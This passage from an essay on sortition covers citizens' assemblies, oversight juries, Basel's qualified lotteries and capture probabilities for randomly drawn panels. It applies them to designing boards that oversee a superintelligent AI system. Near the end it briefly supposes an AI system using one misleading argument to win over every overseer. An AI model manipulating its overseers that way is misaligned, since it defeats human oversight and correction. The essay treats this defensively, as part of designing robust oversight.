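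*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. In principle, the organisers could draw 40 names repeatedly until a draw met every quota. That would take far too long, but a faster program achieved the same result for 78 of 86 real assemblies. Once the quotas are fixed, the organisers have no further discretion, and the result is as unpredictable as possible, which should make bribery harder. However, individuals' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN.

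Most of these steps are necessary only because people can refuse to take part. If service were compulsory, as it is for trial jurors in many countries, organisers could draw a panel directly from the population without asking anyone about their education. Few people would lie about such details to join a discussion of food waste. People would have more reason to infiltrate a panel that could restrain the overseers of a superintelligence, so the case for compulsory service is much stronger there.

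### What governments did with the answers

A well-chosen panel may still have no effect. The usual examples of success are two assemblies in Ireland that, Flanigan and colleagues write, "led to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion". The second, which sat from 2016 to 2018, had 99 citizens and a government-appointed chair, who was a Supreme Court judge. Parliament gave it five topics, and it spent five weekends on the first, the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted said the ban should not stay as it was. A parliamentary committee then examined the assembly's report, and in May 2018 Irish voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%.

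The assembly probably helped by showing politicians that ordinary people would accept a change, but campaigners had been pressing for one for years. The proposal on same-sex marriage came from an earlier convention, in which a third of the members were politicians. In 2015 the government put two of that convention's proposals to voters, who approved same-sex marriage and rejected a lower minimum age for presidents by almost three to one. The assembly's members weren't always selected properly either. In early 2018 the organisers discovered that a recruiter for their polling company had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors as required. This happened after the votes on abortion, but a faction could exploit that sort of breach.

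The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had the much broader task of working out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Its 150 members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" to parliament, to voters or to the officials who write regulations, but he rejected three immediately.

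Accounts differ on what happened to the others. The government claimed to have acted on most of them, at least in part. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth as unchanged and more than half as rejected. For example, the convention had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours, which a government could count as adopting the proposal and a critic as weakening it. The convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

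East Belgium, a German-speaking region of roughly 80,000 people, has what *The New Mathematics of Democracy* calls the first permanent citizens' council with standing power to set an agenda. The council has 24 members who serve for eighteen months, and a third of them leave every six months. It chooses topics for separate assemblies of 25 to 50 residents, which usually meet over about three months. Parliament does not have to adopt the assemblies' recommendations, but it must discuss them in public and give reasons for rejecting any, so politicians cannot quietly ignore a report. A permanent secretary from parliament's staff supports the rotating members, so the arrangement still needs protection against the control of papers and agendas that Michels described.

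### Learning and changing one's mind

There is good evidence that people learn from these events and that many change their opinions. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas brought together random samples of their customers to discuss how to meet future demand. Over a weekend of briefings and discussion, the average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

South Korea used a process closer to a jury trial in 2017, when the government asked a randomly selected panel whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. Supporters and opponents both supplied written material and argued their case in person. At the start, 37% of the 471 participants wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 40.5% wanted to stop. Participants' scores on a factual quiz also rose. The government accepted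 the panel's verdict, and construction resumed.

But neither result proves that the participants judged correctly. The quizzes usually test facts from the briefing, so a panel that had heard a misleading selection of true facts would also improve its score. A large change of opinion can come from either good evidence or skilful steering. The Korean result is more convincing than the Texan one because each side in Korea had a chance to point out what the other had left out.

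The French convention offers some evidence that members do not simply follow their advisers. A governance committee planned the sessions and selected many of the speakers, and lawyers helped turn the proposals into legal text. Many economists favoured a carbon tax, but the members did not propose one. A fuel tax had recently set off the "yellow vest" protests. Citizens may resist expert advice when the subject is familiar and the cost would fall on them. They would find this harder with a subject they had never heard of before the first session.

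### Should a lottery choose lawmakers?

Some philosophers want randomly chosen citizens to do much more than advise. Hélène Landemore proposes a general-purpose national assembly chosen by lot, and Alexander Guerrero would divide lawmaking among many such bodies, each devoted to a single issue. In Guerrero's 2014 version, for example, a body of 300 people serving three-year terms would handle agriculture, with a third replaced every year. They object mainly that elections favour the rich and the candidates they support. *Constituency Juries* (2025) cites research from the United States and several European countries in which policy followed the preferences of the wealthy more closely than those of most other citizens. Under a lottery, money would not help anyone win a seat.

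In the panel discussion, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objected that randomly chosen lawmakers would answer to nobody. Voters can dismiss an elected representative, but they would have to accept whatever a few hundred strangers decided, which she calls "blind deference". She also doubted that such laws would work, because a government that wants people to wear masks or change how they travel has to persuade millions of them, and agreement within a small group doesn't do that. Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati would therefore limit randomly chosen bodies to an advisory role.

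Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a good example of such a role. A small panel of citizens studies a proposal before it goes to a public vote, hears from advocates and experts, and writes a statement that sets out the choice for voters, who still make the decision.

Lafont's argument about accountability is strong, but parties and donors can also use the threat of losing an election to pressure representatives. The more worrying objection is that lawmakers chosen by lottery would be open to influence after their selection. Lobbyists would put them under heavy pressure, and they would have less experience than elected politicians and no party to supply independent advice. Short terms would give lobbyists less time to win them over, but would also make them more dependent on permanent officials. The American research on term limits suggests the same. Guerrero would protect members with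 high pay and restrictions on outside contact. *Constituency Juries* is sceptical because similar measures have had mixed results with elected politicians.

### Testing Bagg's narrower jury

The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks lotteries are valuable. He would leave lawmaking to elected politicians and have randomly selected panels, which he calls citizen oversight juries, approve, reject or investigate particular decisions by other officials. The juries would not make policy themselves.

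A jury might review a regulator's approval of a merger. Somebody with a stake in the approval could appeal, or the review could happen automatically whenever a merger exceeded a certain value. Jury service would be compulsory and last a few days or weeks. One advocate would argue that the regulator had favoured a private interest over the public one, and another would defend the approval. The jurors would then answer yes or no to whether the regulator had favoured the private interest. Depending on the law, a yes would cancel the approval or send it to judges, experts or legislators to reconsider.

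Bagg argues that randomly chosen citizens are resistant to three ways private interests can gain an advantage. These interests can influence who gets appointed or elected, tempt officials with future jobs, and benefit from assumptions that people in the same professional circles share. He also borrows the political theorist Peter Stone's point that a lottery excludes bad reasons for choosing someone only by excluding good ones as well.

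Bagg seems right about future jobs, since a juror who returns to her bakery after two weeks has no regulatory career to protect. A company could still offer her cash, but that is easier to detect than a hint about a job in five years. Bagg would also protect jurors with court methods such as anonymity and monitoring after the trial. His claim about selection needs a qualification, because the Medici controlled a lottery by controlling the list of names. A random jury also avoids the blind spots of regulators but may share the prejudices and blind spots of the general public.

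Bagg then argues that lawmaking would waste these advantages. Laws compete for money and affect one another, so a legislator needs to know about many subjects, which Bagg thinks would take years of training. Every interest group would then have a reason to target the trainers. Dividing the work by subject, as Guerrero suggests, would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide how to split money between hospitals and farms. Bagg is persuasive about the danger, but his conclusion is more confident than his evidence justifies. Elected legislators also rely heavily on staff and lobbyists, and no country has replaced its parliament with a lottery, so he can only predict how such a body would work.

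Bagg then claims that oversight is different because jurors would apply a standard fixed in advance. They could learn enough in days, mostly from two openly partisan advocates, so nobody could present a biased briefing as neutral. Outside accusers would raise most of the questions, which would give the organisers less control over the agenda.

How well randomly chosen citizens can judge technical questions without being steered depends on the question. Whether an official took money from a company is a narrow question. For mergers, though, Bagg would allow a standard as broad as harm to the public interest, which might include dangerous concentrations of power. Jurors would need to understand the industry to apply it, and reviewing a decision would become harder to distinguish from making policy. Bagg replies that people can often recognise a bad outcome without agreeing on the best one.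 They may not know which auction design would raise the most money for the state, but they know that the auctioneer should not take bribes. This is a good defence of letting jurors decide narrow questions, but it is less convincing for broad ones.

The contest between advocates also has to be reasonably equal. In a civil trial, each side can usually force the other to hand over documents. If a regulator could keep its files secret, the challenger would have to guess what was in them, and the jury would hear only one informed account. So oversight juries would need a power to obtain evidence, and challengers would need enough money to use it. An advocate helped by a highly persuasive AI would also have an advantage.

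Bagg cites research suggesting that critics have exaggerated jurors' difficulties with expert testimony. But even fairly accurate juries could do harm if they reviewed too many rulings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rulings result from capture. If juries reviewed all 1,000, catching 80% of the captured rulings and wrongly condemning 10% of the honest ones, they would condemn 40 captured rulings and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of the rulings they condemned would be honest. If they heard only 100 challenged rulings, half of them captured, they would condemn 40 captured rulings and five honest ones. This supports Bagg's idea of starting with specific accusations rather than automatically reviewing every large decision. It also suggests that a guilty verdict should usually lead to another review instead of cancelling the ruling.

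Bagg worries most that another body with a veto would block reforms and protect the status quo. But in his summary of the article, he also says the threat of review would make capture much rarer, a benefit that wouldn't appear in the juries' verdicts. This is plausible, because a company gains less from a captured regulator if a jury of strangers may later undo the favour. Athens used its closing audits in a similar way. No modern government has tested the idea on the scale Bagg has in mind, however, and he presents the juries as something to experiment with in addition to courts and expert panels.

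Lafont's complaint about accountability applies to these jurors too, since nobody could vote them out. It has less force here because they could not write a law or choose the next case, and they would disband after the verdict.

### Juries for members of parliament

*Constituency Juries* extends the idea from officials to elected politicians. Every member of parliament would face a jury of about 50 randomly chosen constituents. Service would be compulsory and last three months. Once a month, the jurors would spend most of a week preparing and then question their representative in public. A third of them would leave after each session. They could censure the representative or, in serious cases, trigger a new election for the seat.

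A parliament of 500 members would have 25,000 jurors serving at any time and need 100,000 people a year. This would be expensive, but a lobbyist would also have to spend a lot to win over so many people before they left. Overlapping terms would let experienced jurors teach new ones, which should make both less dependent on permanent staff. Political parties would check the official information about legislation and could add their own.

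The week of preparation is meant to reduce the risk that the representative will steer the jurors, but it creates some risk that the people who prepare them will. The article also describes a version in which jurors would hear the representative once and vote without talking to one another, much as Athenian jurors did. That would leave outsiders almost no time to reach them. But representatives are professional persuaders, skilled at explaining why there was no alternative, and unprepared jurors might well defer to them.

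The jurors' question would be rather open by Bagg's standards, because they would decide for themselves what makes a good representative and might have to consider taxes one month and a war the next. A jury of 50 could also differ from its constituency by chance. If 45% of constituents wanted to remove their representative, there would be about a 20% chance that a majority of a random jury did. Requiring 30 votes out of 50 would cut this to about 2%. The article proposes requiring a majority in two successive sessions and suggests that a larger majority might be better. Two sessions would give less protection than two separate juries, because two-thirds of the jurors would serve in both.

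The most important safeguard is that the jury could not remove anyone. It could only ask the voters to decide again, which answers much of Lafont's objection. The representatives it would watch may be harder to convince, and they may be able to prevent it from being created. In 2006 Ségolène Royal, who was seeking the French presidency, suggested that citizens' juries should regularly hear politicians account for their work. A poll found 59% of the public in favour and 34% against, but politicians from several parties attacked the idea, and one compared it to the people's courts of Pol Pot and Mao. Royal withdrew it within a week.

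### Which questions suit a lay jury?

A jury might be asked whether a protective superintelligence is safe, or whether its overseers broke their rules by installing an update before the independent testers had reported. The second question is much more suitable for people who have two weeks and no training.

The question of whether an update was reported on time has two possible answers, and a rule written before the dispute defines what counts as a breach. Jurors need to know the dates of the update and the report, not how the system works. People with no special training can follow this evidence, as with the Receivers' accounts in Athens. If the answer depends on a technical fact, such as whether an update changed the shutdown procedure, it helps if experts who work for neither side can check that fact separately.

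Somebody outside the board must also be able to see the records, bring the accusation and argue it before the jury, because an overseer who is the only source of evidence can steer even a randomly chosen jury. The overseers should not word the jury's question either, since that would give them another way to steer it. If the question were "Did the board act reasonably to prevent a catastrophe?", the board could offer a defence that hardly anyone could refute. A narrower question, such as "Did the board wait for the testers' report?", avoids this problem.

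A jury that wrongly sends an update back for another week of tests has probably done little damage, unless the update was urgent, but one that wrongly shuts down the system during an attack might cause the disaster the system was built to prevent. Lay judgment is therefore safest where a wrong verdict leads to a delay or a second review, and where jurors can say that a rule was broken without deciding what the overseers should do next.

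## What happens when lots are drawn only among the qualified?

A jury of ordinary citizens can decide whether a board installed an update before the testers had reported, but a lottery open to everyone would give most of the testing jobs to people who could not carry out the tests or understand the results. Athens avoided this problem by electing its master-builders and generals. A qualified lottery tries to avoid it while still relying on chance, by drawing only among people who have passed a test of competence. The economists Bruno Frey and Margit Osterloh and the sociologist Katja Rost argue for this method in *Die Rationalität des qualifizierten Losverfahrens* ("The rationality of the qualified lottery", 2021).

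### What the draw removes and what it costs

Suppose a safety agency needs a chief inspector, and four of its twelve applicants pass the test. In an ordinary appointment, a panel of five picks one of the four, so an applicant who wins over three panel members gets the job. If the job is worth $200,000 to her, she might spend a large part of that on bribes or favours. In a qualified lottery, the job goes to one of the four at random. She has a 25% chance whether or not the panel likes her, so once she has passed the test, she has nobody to win over. The agency still gets an inspector who passed the test.

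Corruption could move to the test. A failed applicant could bribe an examiner to add him to the list, although this would give him only a 20% chance of being drawn. An applicant who had passed could double her chances by getting two rivals struck off. The lottery therefore removes the reward for courting the selectors only if they have no discretion over who passes. Otherwise it reduces the reward, and does so more when the list is long. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2026) make a related case in *Can lotteries improve procurement outcomes?* for using lotteries in public procurement where weak institutions keep producing bad contract awards.

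How much the agency loses by drawing lots depends on how far the best candidate stands out. If the four applicants scored 74, 73, 72 and 71, the draw would produce an average of 72.5, which is 1.5 points below the top score. That difference is probably smaller than the error in the test. If they scored 90, 73, 72 and 71, the agency would lose 13.5 points on average and have a 75% chance of missing the one outstanding applicant.

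Frey and colleagues reply that nobody can identify the best candidate anyway, because even very clever people reach different decisions from the same facts and there is no agreed way to weigh expertise against, for example, social skills. Selectors who can't rank the candidates may still be able to tell who is qualified, since separating competent people from incompetent ones is usually easier than ranking the competent ones. The reply is therefore reasonable for most appointments, but it is weak for the rare case in which everyone can see who is best.

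They also expect a lottery to attract better applicants. In a laboratory experiment they cite, three times as many high-performing women applied under a qualified lottery as under an ordinary competition. If outsiders avoid real competitions because they expect insiders to win, the larger field a lottery attracts might make up for some of what is lost by choosing at random.

### Basel's shortlists

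The Swiss city-state of Basel used qualified lotteries for most of the eighteenth century. Its councillors served for life and mostly elected their own colleagues. By 1666 the Burckhardt family held three of the four most important political positions (Geweke and Rost, 2025, *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development*). In 1688 the city introduced secret voting and began to exclude a random third of the electors before each election so that nobody would know whose vote to buy, but often this only made corruption more expensive.

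In 1718 Basel went further, using lots to exclude between half and two-thirds of the electors and to divide the rest into three groups. Each group elected one candidate, and a lottery chose among the three. From 1740 there were six groups and six candidates. A bribed elector had at most an even chance of voting, and a candidate who won a group's nomination had only a one-in-three chance of winning the lottery, or one in six from 1740.

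The random groups also helped minorities. A faction with 60% of a large electorate would win every straight vote, but it would have a majority in only about 71% of random groups of seven electors. Each group's candidate has the same chance in the final draw, so the faction would fill about 71% of the seats.

Geweke and Rost compared Basel with Zurich, a similar city that had discussed lotteries but rejected them. They measured the concentration of power by squaring each family's share of a council's seats, adding up the squares and multiplying by 10,000. On Basel's secret council, the 13 men who in effect governed the city, the index would be 769 if every member came from a different family, and 1,479 if one family held four seats and nine others held one each. Relative to the decade before the reform, the secret council's index was consistently lower in Basel than in Zurich after 1718. The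 small council, which was larger and handled daily business, showed the same pattern about ten years later.

Merchants gained seats on the secret council at the expense of men who lived on investments and property. Trade and revenue from trade taxes also grew faster in Basel than in Zurich. The economic results are less certain than the political ones, because a comparison of two cities can't rule out that something else changed in one of them. Basel also did not adopt the lottery at random, since it had gone through an uprising in 1690–91 and its clergy supported reform while Zurich's supported the government.

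Part of the change came about because nobody could count on getting a post, so fewer men planned a career in government. Merchants, who had other work, took their place. This is good if careerists are the problem, but people might no longer think it worthwhile to spend ten years learning a specialism that an agency needs.

*Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest* (Doehne and Rost, 2026) provides the best evidence about nepotism. Doehne and Rost used records of 22,017 male citizens to test whether family ties predicted who got an entry-level political office. Being born into the right family, marrying into one or having close connections with several became more useful as the number of citizens grew, but these ties lost their importance under the qualified lottery.

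The University of Basel had the same trouble with powerful families and adopted a similar procedure for professors in 1718. Candidates first had to prove their qualifications to the university's governing body. If two or three were eligible, a lottery decided between them. If more than three were eligible, the professors were split at random into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret ballot, and a lottery chose among the nominees.

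The mathematician Johann Bernoulli, a Basel professor, welcomed the reform of 1718 and wrote of "how much joy this new constitution caused". His son Daniel, who became one of the century's leading physicists, then lost a draw for the chair of logic, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website. *Daniel Bernoulli's Research in Basel* (2023) recounts that Daniel left for St Petersburg in 1725 and did not get a chair in Basel until 1733, when he got one in anatomy and botany. Without the lottery he might have got a chair sooner, though possibly because of his family name.

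Leonhard Euler is a more famous but less certain example. UNI NOVA (2007), the university's magazine, attributes his failure to get the chair of physics to the lottery, and he then had to make his career abroad. But he was only about nineteen when he applied, as *Euler* (2014) notes, and the electors may have left him off the shortlist, a mistake an ordinary committee could easily have made too.

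### Do leaders behave better if they know they were lucky?

Advocates also claim that a lottery makes leaders more modest. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* on 864 students in Zurich, divided into groups of six. Everyone took a quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In some groups the top scorer became the leader, in others a lottery among all six chose the leader, and in the rest a lottery chose one of the three best scorers, as at Basel.

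The leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group. An equal split gave everyone 210 units. The other options gave the leader 220, 270 or 370 units and each other member 190, 130 or 10. A leader who chose the last option gained 160 units compared with an equal split, while the group as a whole lost 840. Berger and colleagues counted the last two options as selfish. They also asked participants to estimate their quiz scores and classed those who guessed too high as overconfident.

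| | Top scorer leads | Lottery among all six | Lottery among top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average quiz score | 15.5 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Selfish choices by overconfident leaders | 11 of 28 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 25 |
| Selfish choices by other leaders | 4 of 20 | 8 of 31 | 10 of 23 |
| Selfish choices by all leaders | 15 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

Overconfident leaders were much less selfish when they came from the qualified lottery than when they had won the competition. Berger and colleagues conclude that the lottery reduces hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They also asked another 168 students what a fair split would be, to check whether the competition's winners might have deserved more. Only 7% of those asked about the competition thought a selfish option was appropriate.

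But the other leaders moved in the opposite direction, and the two effects almost cancelled out. A follower who receives 10 units is no better off if the leader who kept the rest had underestimated his own quiz score. Across all leaders, the method of selection made no significant difference to selfishness, but the qualified lottery reduced leaders' average quiz score by more than three points. That average was hardly higher than under the open lottery, partly because the students in the open-lottery groups happened to do slightly better on the quiz.

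Berger and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that a well-designed qualified lottery always beats pure competition. The proof assumes that introducing chance completely removes the trigger for misconduct, which is what the experiment was supposed to test. The case for qualified lotteries is stronger without the claim about modesty. Basel's electors had good reason to fear bribery and family influence, and a lottery can reduce both even if it doesn't improve the winner's character.

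### The Swiss vote on drawing judges by lot

In November 2021 the Swiss voted on whether to choose the judges of their Federal Supreme Court by lot. Parliament elects these judges for renewable six-year terms, and the parties divide the seats roughly according to their strength. Under the Justice Initiative, a commission of experts would have decided which candidates were suitable, and a lottery would have chosen among them. The judges would have served until some years after the normal retirement age without facing re-election.

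Supporters of the lottery objected mainly to the political parties' role in choosing judges. In an interview with Forum Pfarrblatt (2021), Frey said that most ordinary people would not want judges to belong to a party, and Osterloh said a lottery would guarantee more independent judges. Frey and colleagues added that a lottery would bring in capable outsiders and represent groups that selectors overlook. They thought politicians opposed lotteries partly because lotteries would reduce politicians' power.

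The government and parliament replied that judges should be chosen for their suitability and by democratic vote, not by chance. They also argued that sharing seats among the parties kept a range of political views on the court, and that the existing system had worked well. About 68% of voters rejected the initiative, as did every canton.

Osterloh's word "guarantee" was too strong, because the government would have appointed the expert commission. The initiative's lottery would have stopped parties from picking their favourites among the approved candidates, while ending re-election would have stopped them from punishing judges for unwelcome rulings. Switzerland could have ended re-election without adopting the lottery. The opponents' strongest point was that judges gain legitimacy from being elected by the people's representatives, whereas judges chosen by lottery would have had only the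 approval of a commission that nobody elected.

Some people may also simply dislike open lotteries. *Rituals of Reason* (2025) reports experiments in which participants could choose between an open lottery and another procedure that was just as unpredictable. They showed an aversion to the lottery, particularly when the alternative looked like a reward for merit. Even if the objection is irrational, it would be a practical difficulty for any board whose decisions depend on public acceptance.

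### Research grants

Research funders have been more willing to experiment. Berger and colleagues mention that the Health Research Council of New Zealand and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have both awarded grants partly at random. Reviewers screen the applications, and a lottery chooses among those that are good enough. The main reason is that academics can spend a great deal of time ranking projects of similar quality and still do little better than chance.

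Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for the New Zealand council's Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported it for other types of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so the hoped-for saving of effort seems to have been mainly for reviewers.

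This suggests that applicants will accept a draw if they trust the screening and the sums are modest, but it doesn't show that a lottery funds better research than a committee. A funder could test this by running both methods on similar applications and comparing the results years later. Grants are also a low-stakes test of lotteries, because a disappointing project wastes one grant, while a barely competent overseer might approve a dangerous change to the system.

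### Who decides who is qualified?

In all these cases, somebody controls entry to the draw. Florence had an honest draw for decades, but the Medici still took over by controlling which names went into the bags. A lottery among the qualified makes this even easier, because the certifiers can reject opponents as incompetent and few outsiders will be able to contradict them. The obvious ways to certify people are to leave it to those already in office, set an examination, or use several rival bodies.

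Incumbents know the work best, but they also gain the most from approving their friends. Basel reduced this problem by drawing lots to decide which incumbents could nominate. Incumbents could still keep outsiders out of the pool, because only citizens could hold office and the craftsmen who dominated the great council made it increasingly hard for newcomers to become citizens. Geweke and Rost found that the lottery spread power more evenly among those already eligible but did not open office to a wider part of the population.

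An examination is harder to rig if the examiners publish the pass mark beforehand and don't know whose paper they are marking. A candidate who fails can also ask for a second marking. But examiners tend to test what is easy to mark. The quiz in the hubris experiment asked for the capital of Vietnam, which has little to do with leading a group. An examination for overseers could test whether they understand how engineers trained the system, but would probably reveal much less about whether they would tell a powerful company that its safety tests had failed.

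A demanding test also gives more power to whoever sets it. If a corrupt examiner slips a friend into the pool, the friend has a one in four chance of the post when three others pass, but only one in 300 when 299 others do. The standard should therefore be no higher than the job requires.

Rival bodies could check one another. For example, a national academy of sciences, an audit office and an association of universities could each assess every candidate. If a company captured one of these bodies and one approval were enough, the captured body could fill the pool with the company's friends. If candidates needed all three approvals, it could keep out every critic. If they needed two, it could not admit anyone the other two had both rejected or exclude anyone they had both accepted, but it would still decide the cases in which they disagreed.

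Requiring approval from two of three bodies is the most robust of these rules, and the bodies could use anonymous examinations as part of their evidence. The rule only works if the bodies are independent. If the members of all three used to work for the same company, or hope to work there next, the company would in effect control all three votes.

### When the experts come from a few companies

This would be a serious problem for a protective superintelligence. The people who understood the system best would probably be those who had built it, and only a few companies might have the money to build anything similar. Suppose 600 people could pass the test and 450 of them had worked for one of three companies. A board of nine drawn by lot from that pool would include about seven people from those companies on average, and they would have a 95% chance of holding a majority.

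Some of these people would own shares that rose or fell with the board's decisions. Others would have to judge work by their former colleagues, or methods they had helped to invent. Those from a competitor might be too harsh on the company that built the system. The lottery would not correct for these conflicts of interest, because it treats the 600 as equally suitable.

A small pool also weakens the protection against bribery. If overseers were drawn from a million citizens, a company could not afford to court them all. With 600 experts, it could spend $10,000 a year on each, in consulting fees, conference trips and research funding, and reach whoever was drawn for $6 million a year. The payments would begin before anyone held office, so a rule against gifts to overseers would not cover them.

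The most direct remedy is to exclude anyone with a recent job or a financial interest in the companies. In the example this would leave as few as 150 people, some of whom might depend on company money for their research. Their knowledge might also be out of date, because the companies would not have shown them the newest systems. A softer rule would admit former employees but cap their seats, much as Venice allowed each family only one member on a committee. With a limit of one seat for each of the three companies, at least six of the nine members would come from elsewhere, so the board would have some inside knowledge without a company majority.

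Lowering the standard and training the winners afterwards would enlarge the pool much further. But if the company did the training, it would get to teach the board what counted as safe. Public money could instead pay for universities or government laboratories to train experts and give them access to the systems. This would take years, so it would have to start well before the first draw. Otherwise the companies would control the pool by deciding whom to hire and what to let them see.

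## How large must a panel be, and how long should it serve?

Even careful certifiers would let some captured candidates into the pool, because a person who secretly serves a company can pass an examination as well as anyone else. If designers know roughly how many captured candidates the pool contains, they can calculate how large a panel must be to make a captured majority unlikely. They also have to allow for members who become captured after the lottery picks them.

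### The chance of a bad draw

Suppose a company has captured 30% of a large pool, and a lottery picks a panel of 11 that decides by majority. The company needs six members. The chance of getting exactly six is 462 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁵ = 5.66%, where 462 is the number of ways to choose six people from eleven. The chance of exactly seven is 1.73%, and of eight or more 0.43%, so the company controls the panel 7.8% of the time. For a panel with an odd number of members *n* and a captured share *p*, the formula is

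P(captured majority) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n.

A 101-member panel drawn from the same pool would have a captured majority about once in 77,000 draws, because a large draw closely matches the pool, as in Genoa. If the pool is small, the risk is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because each captured person drawn leaves fewer captured people in the pool.

Repeating the draw every year raises the chance of a captured majority at some point. The table shows the chance of a captured majority in a single draw and, after the slash, in at least one of a hundred annual draws.

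| Panel size | 20% of pool captured | 30% captured | 40% captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2% / 69% | 7.8% / 99.97% | 25% / almost 100% |
| 51 | 1 in 1.2 million / 1 in 12,000 | 0.14% / 13% | 7.4% / 99.95% |
| 101 | 1 in 119 billion / 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 77,000 / 0.13% | 2.1% / 88% |

With 30% of the pool captured, the panel of 11 is more likely than not to fail within nine years. The panel of 101 has about a one in 800 chance of failing within a century, but if the true share captured is 40%, that chance rises to 88%. Keeping the risk of failure over a century below one in a thousand takes 105 members at 30% and about 450 at 40%. Nobody could measure secret loyalties to within ten percentage points, so a sensible designer would choose a panel much larger than the best estimate required.

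The effect of repeated draws depends on whether a later panel can undo the damage done by a captured one. If it can, the relevant measure is the time spent under captured panels. For the panel of 11, that averages 7.8 years in a hundred whether the draw is held every year or every ten years, though more frequent draws shorten each period of capture. If a single captured panel could make itself permanent, the relevant measure is the chance of ever getting one. Over a century, that chance is 99.97% with annual draws, 56% with a draw every ten years and 7.8% with one draw for life. Staggered ten-year terms, with some seats changing each year, fall between the annual and the ten-yearly draw.

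Mowbray and Gollmann's figures show how many Venetian electors an attacker must corrupt in a single election. Assessing an office with no end date requires similar figures for all its draws combined.

A stricter voting rule can partly make up for a small panel. If any dangerous instruction needed nine votes out of 11, a company with 30% of the pool would control nine seats in only 0.06% of draws, or a 5.6% chance over a century. But three captured members could then block any such instruction, and at least three would be on the panel in 69% of draws. The rule therefore suits decisions where doing nothing is safe, such as whether to give the system new powers, but would be a poor way to decide whether to shut down a system that had begun to misbehave.

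### Members who change after the draw

Long terms look attractive because they mean fewer draws, but they also give outsiders more time to win members over. A simple model shows how the two dangers interact. All its numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly overseers of a superintelligence would learn or be won over.

Every seat has a term of *T* years, and the terms are staggered so that members' time in office is spread evenly between zero and *T*. Outsiders capture the remaining independent members at a steady rate of 10% a year, and captured members never recover. Members start with no relevant competence and learn with a time constant of two years, which means that they reach 63% of full competence after two years and 86% after four. Averaging over a term gives

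captured share = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.1T)) / (0.1T)

competence = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/2)) / (T/2).

The first two columns of results below assume that every new member is independent. The last two assume that 30% of the pool is already captured, and the final column gives each member of a 101-seat panel the average chance of being captured.

| Term | Captured share, clean pool | Competence | Captured share, 30% of pool captured | Chance of a captured majority among 101 |
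|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 21% | 33% | 1 in 3,500 |
| 4 years | 18% | 57% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 years | 37% | 80% | 56% | 88% |

A panel of 101 drawn from this pool starts with a captured majority once in 77,000 draws. With four-year terms, the chance that the panel has a captured majority at any given moment is about one in sixteen, and with ten-year terms it usually has one. A large panel protects against an unlucky draw, but it does not stop a steady drift that raises the average member's chance of capture above one half.

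At any capture rate and any speed of learning, longer terms raise both competence and the captured share. Competence levels off once the term is several times the learning period, while capture keeps rising as long as independent members remain. In the table, lengthening the term from one year to four adds 36 points of competence and 13 of capture, but lengthening it from four to ten adds only 23 of competence and 19 of capture. Anything that speeds up learning, such as the German Greens' two years of shared work, therefore reduces the competence lost by shortening terms.

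The best term length depends on how quickly members are captured. One could score each arrangement by members' average competence, counting captured members as zero. The score then peaks at a term of about fifteen years if the capture rate is 2% a year, seven years if it is 10% and five years if it is 20%. Even this score overrates long terms, because a skilled captured member does active harm. Any argument for a particular term length therefore relies on an estimate of the capture rate, which the bribery experiments and studies of term limits do not provide for AI overseers.

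### When capture comes in groups

Both calculations assume that each member is corrupted independently of the others. The assumption is common in computer science too. *IRS* (2023), which analyses rewards in a cryptocurrency, assumes that an attacker corrupts each computer with the same fixed probability and shows that most large committees will then be safe.

People are more likely to change sides together than independently. Suppose a panel of 99 consists of eleven groups of nine former colleagues, and each group always ends up on the same side. If a company has captured 30% of such groups, its chance of a majority is 7.8%, the same as for a panel of 11, so the other 88 members add no protection. A shared shock is worse. If there is a 1% chance each year of an event that wins over most of the pool at once, such as a merger of the main employers or a very persuasive falsehood, the chance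 of at least one in a century is 63%, however many members the panel has.

Correlation between captures doesn't change the average captured share in the term-length model, but it does make panels more often wholly captured or wholly independent. For overseers this may be the most serious weakness in the arithmetic, since an AI system that found an argument capable of misleading one member could use it on the rest. Choosing members from different countries, professions and employers would help against the merger, but it might not protect a panel from such an argument.

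### Committees that last for one message

Computer scientists face a version of this problem when thousands of computers must agree on a record and some of them belong to attackers. In a cryptocurrency, for instance, a thief who could get different users to accept different records could spend the same money twice. Having every computer vote on everything is too slow, so some systems draw a committee by lot.

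*Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017) describes a cryptocurrency that draws a new committee for every step of every decision. Each user's computer combines a secret key with a public random number to get a result that nobody else can predict. If the result falls within a winning range, the user is on the committee and can prove it. Nobody else knows this until the user sends a vote with the proof attached. Committee members "speak just once", so an attacker who bribes or disables them after seeing their votes is too late.

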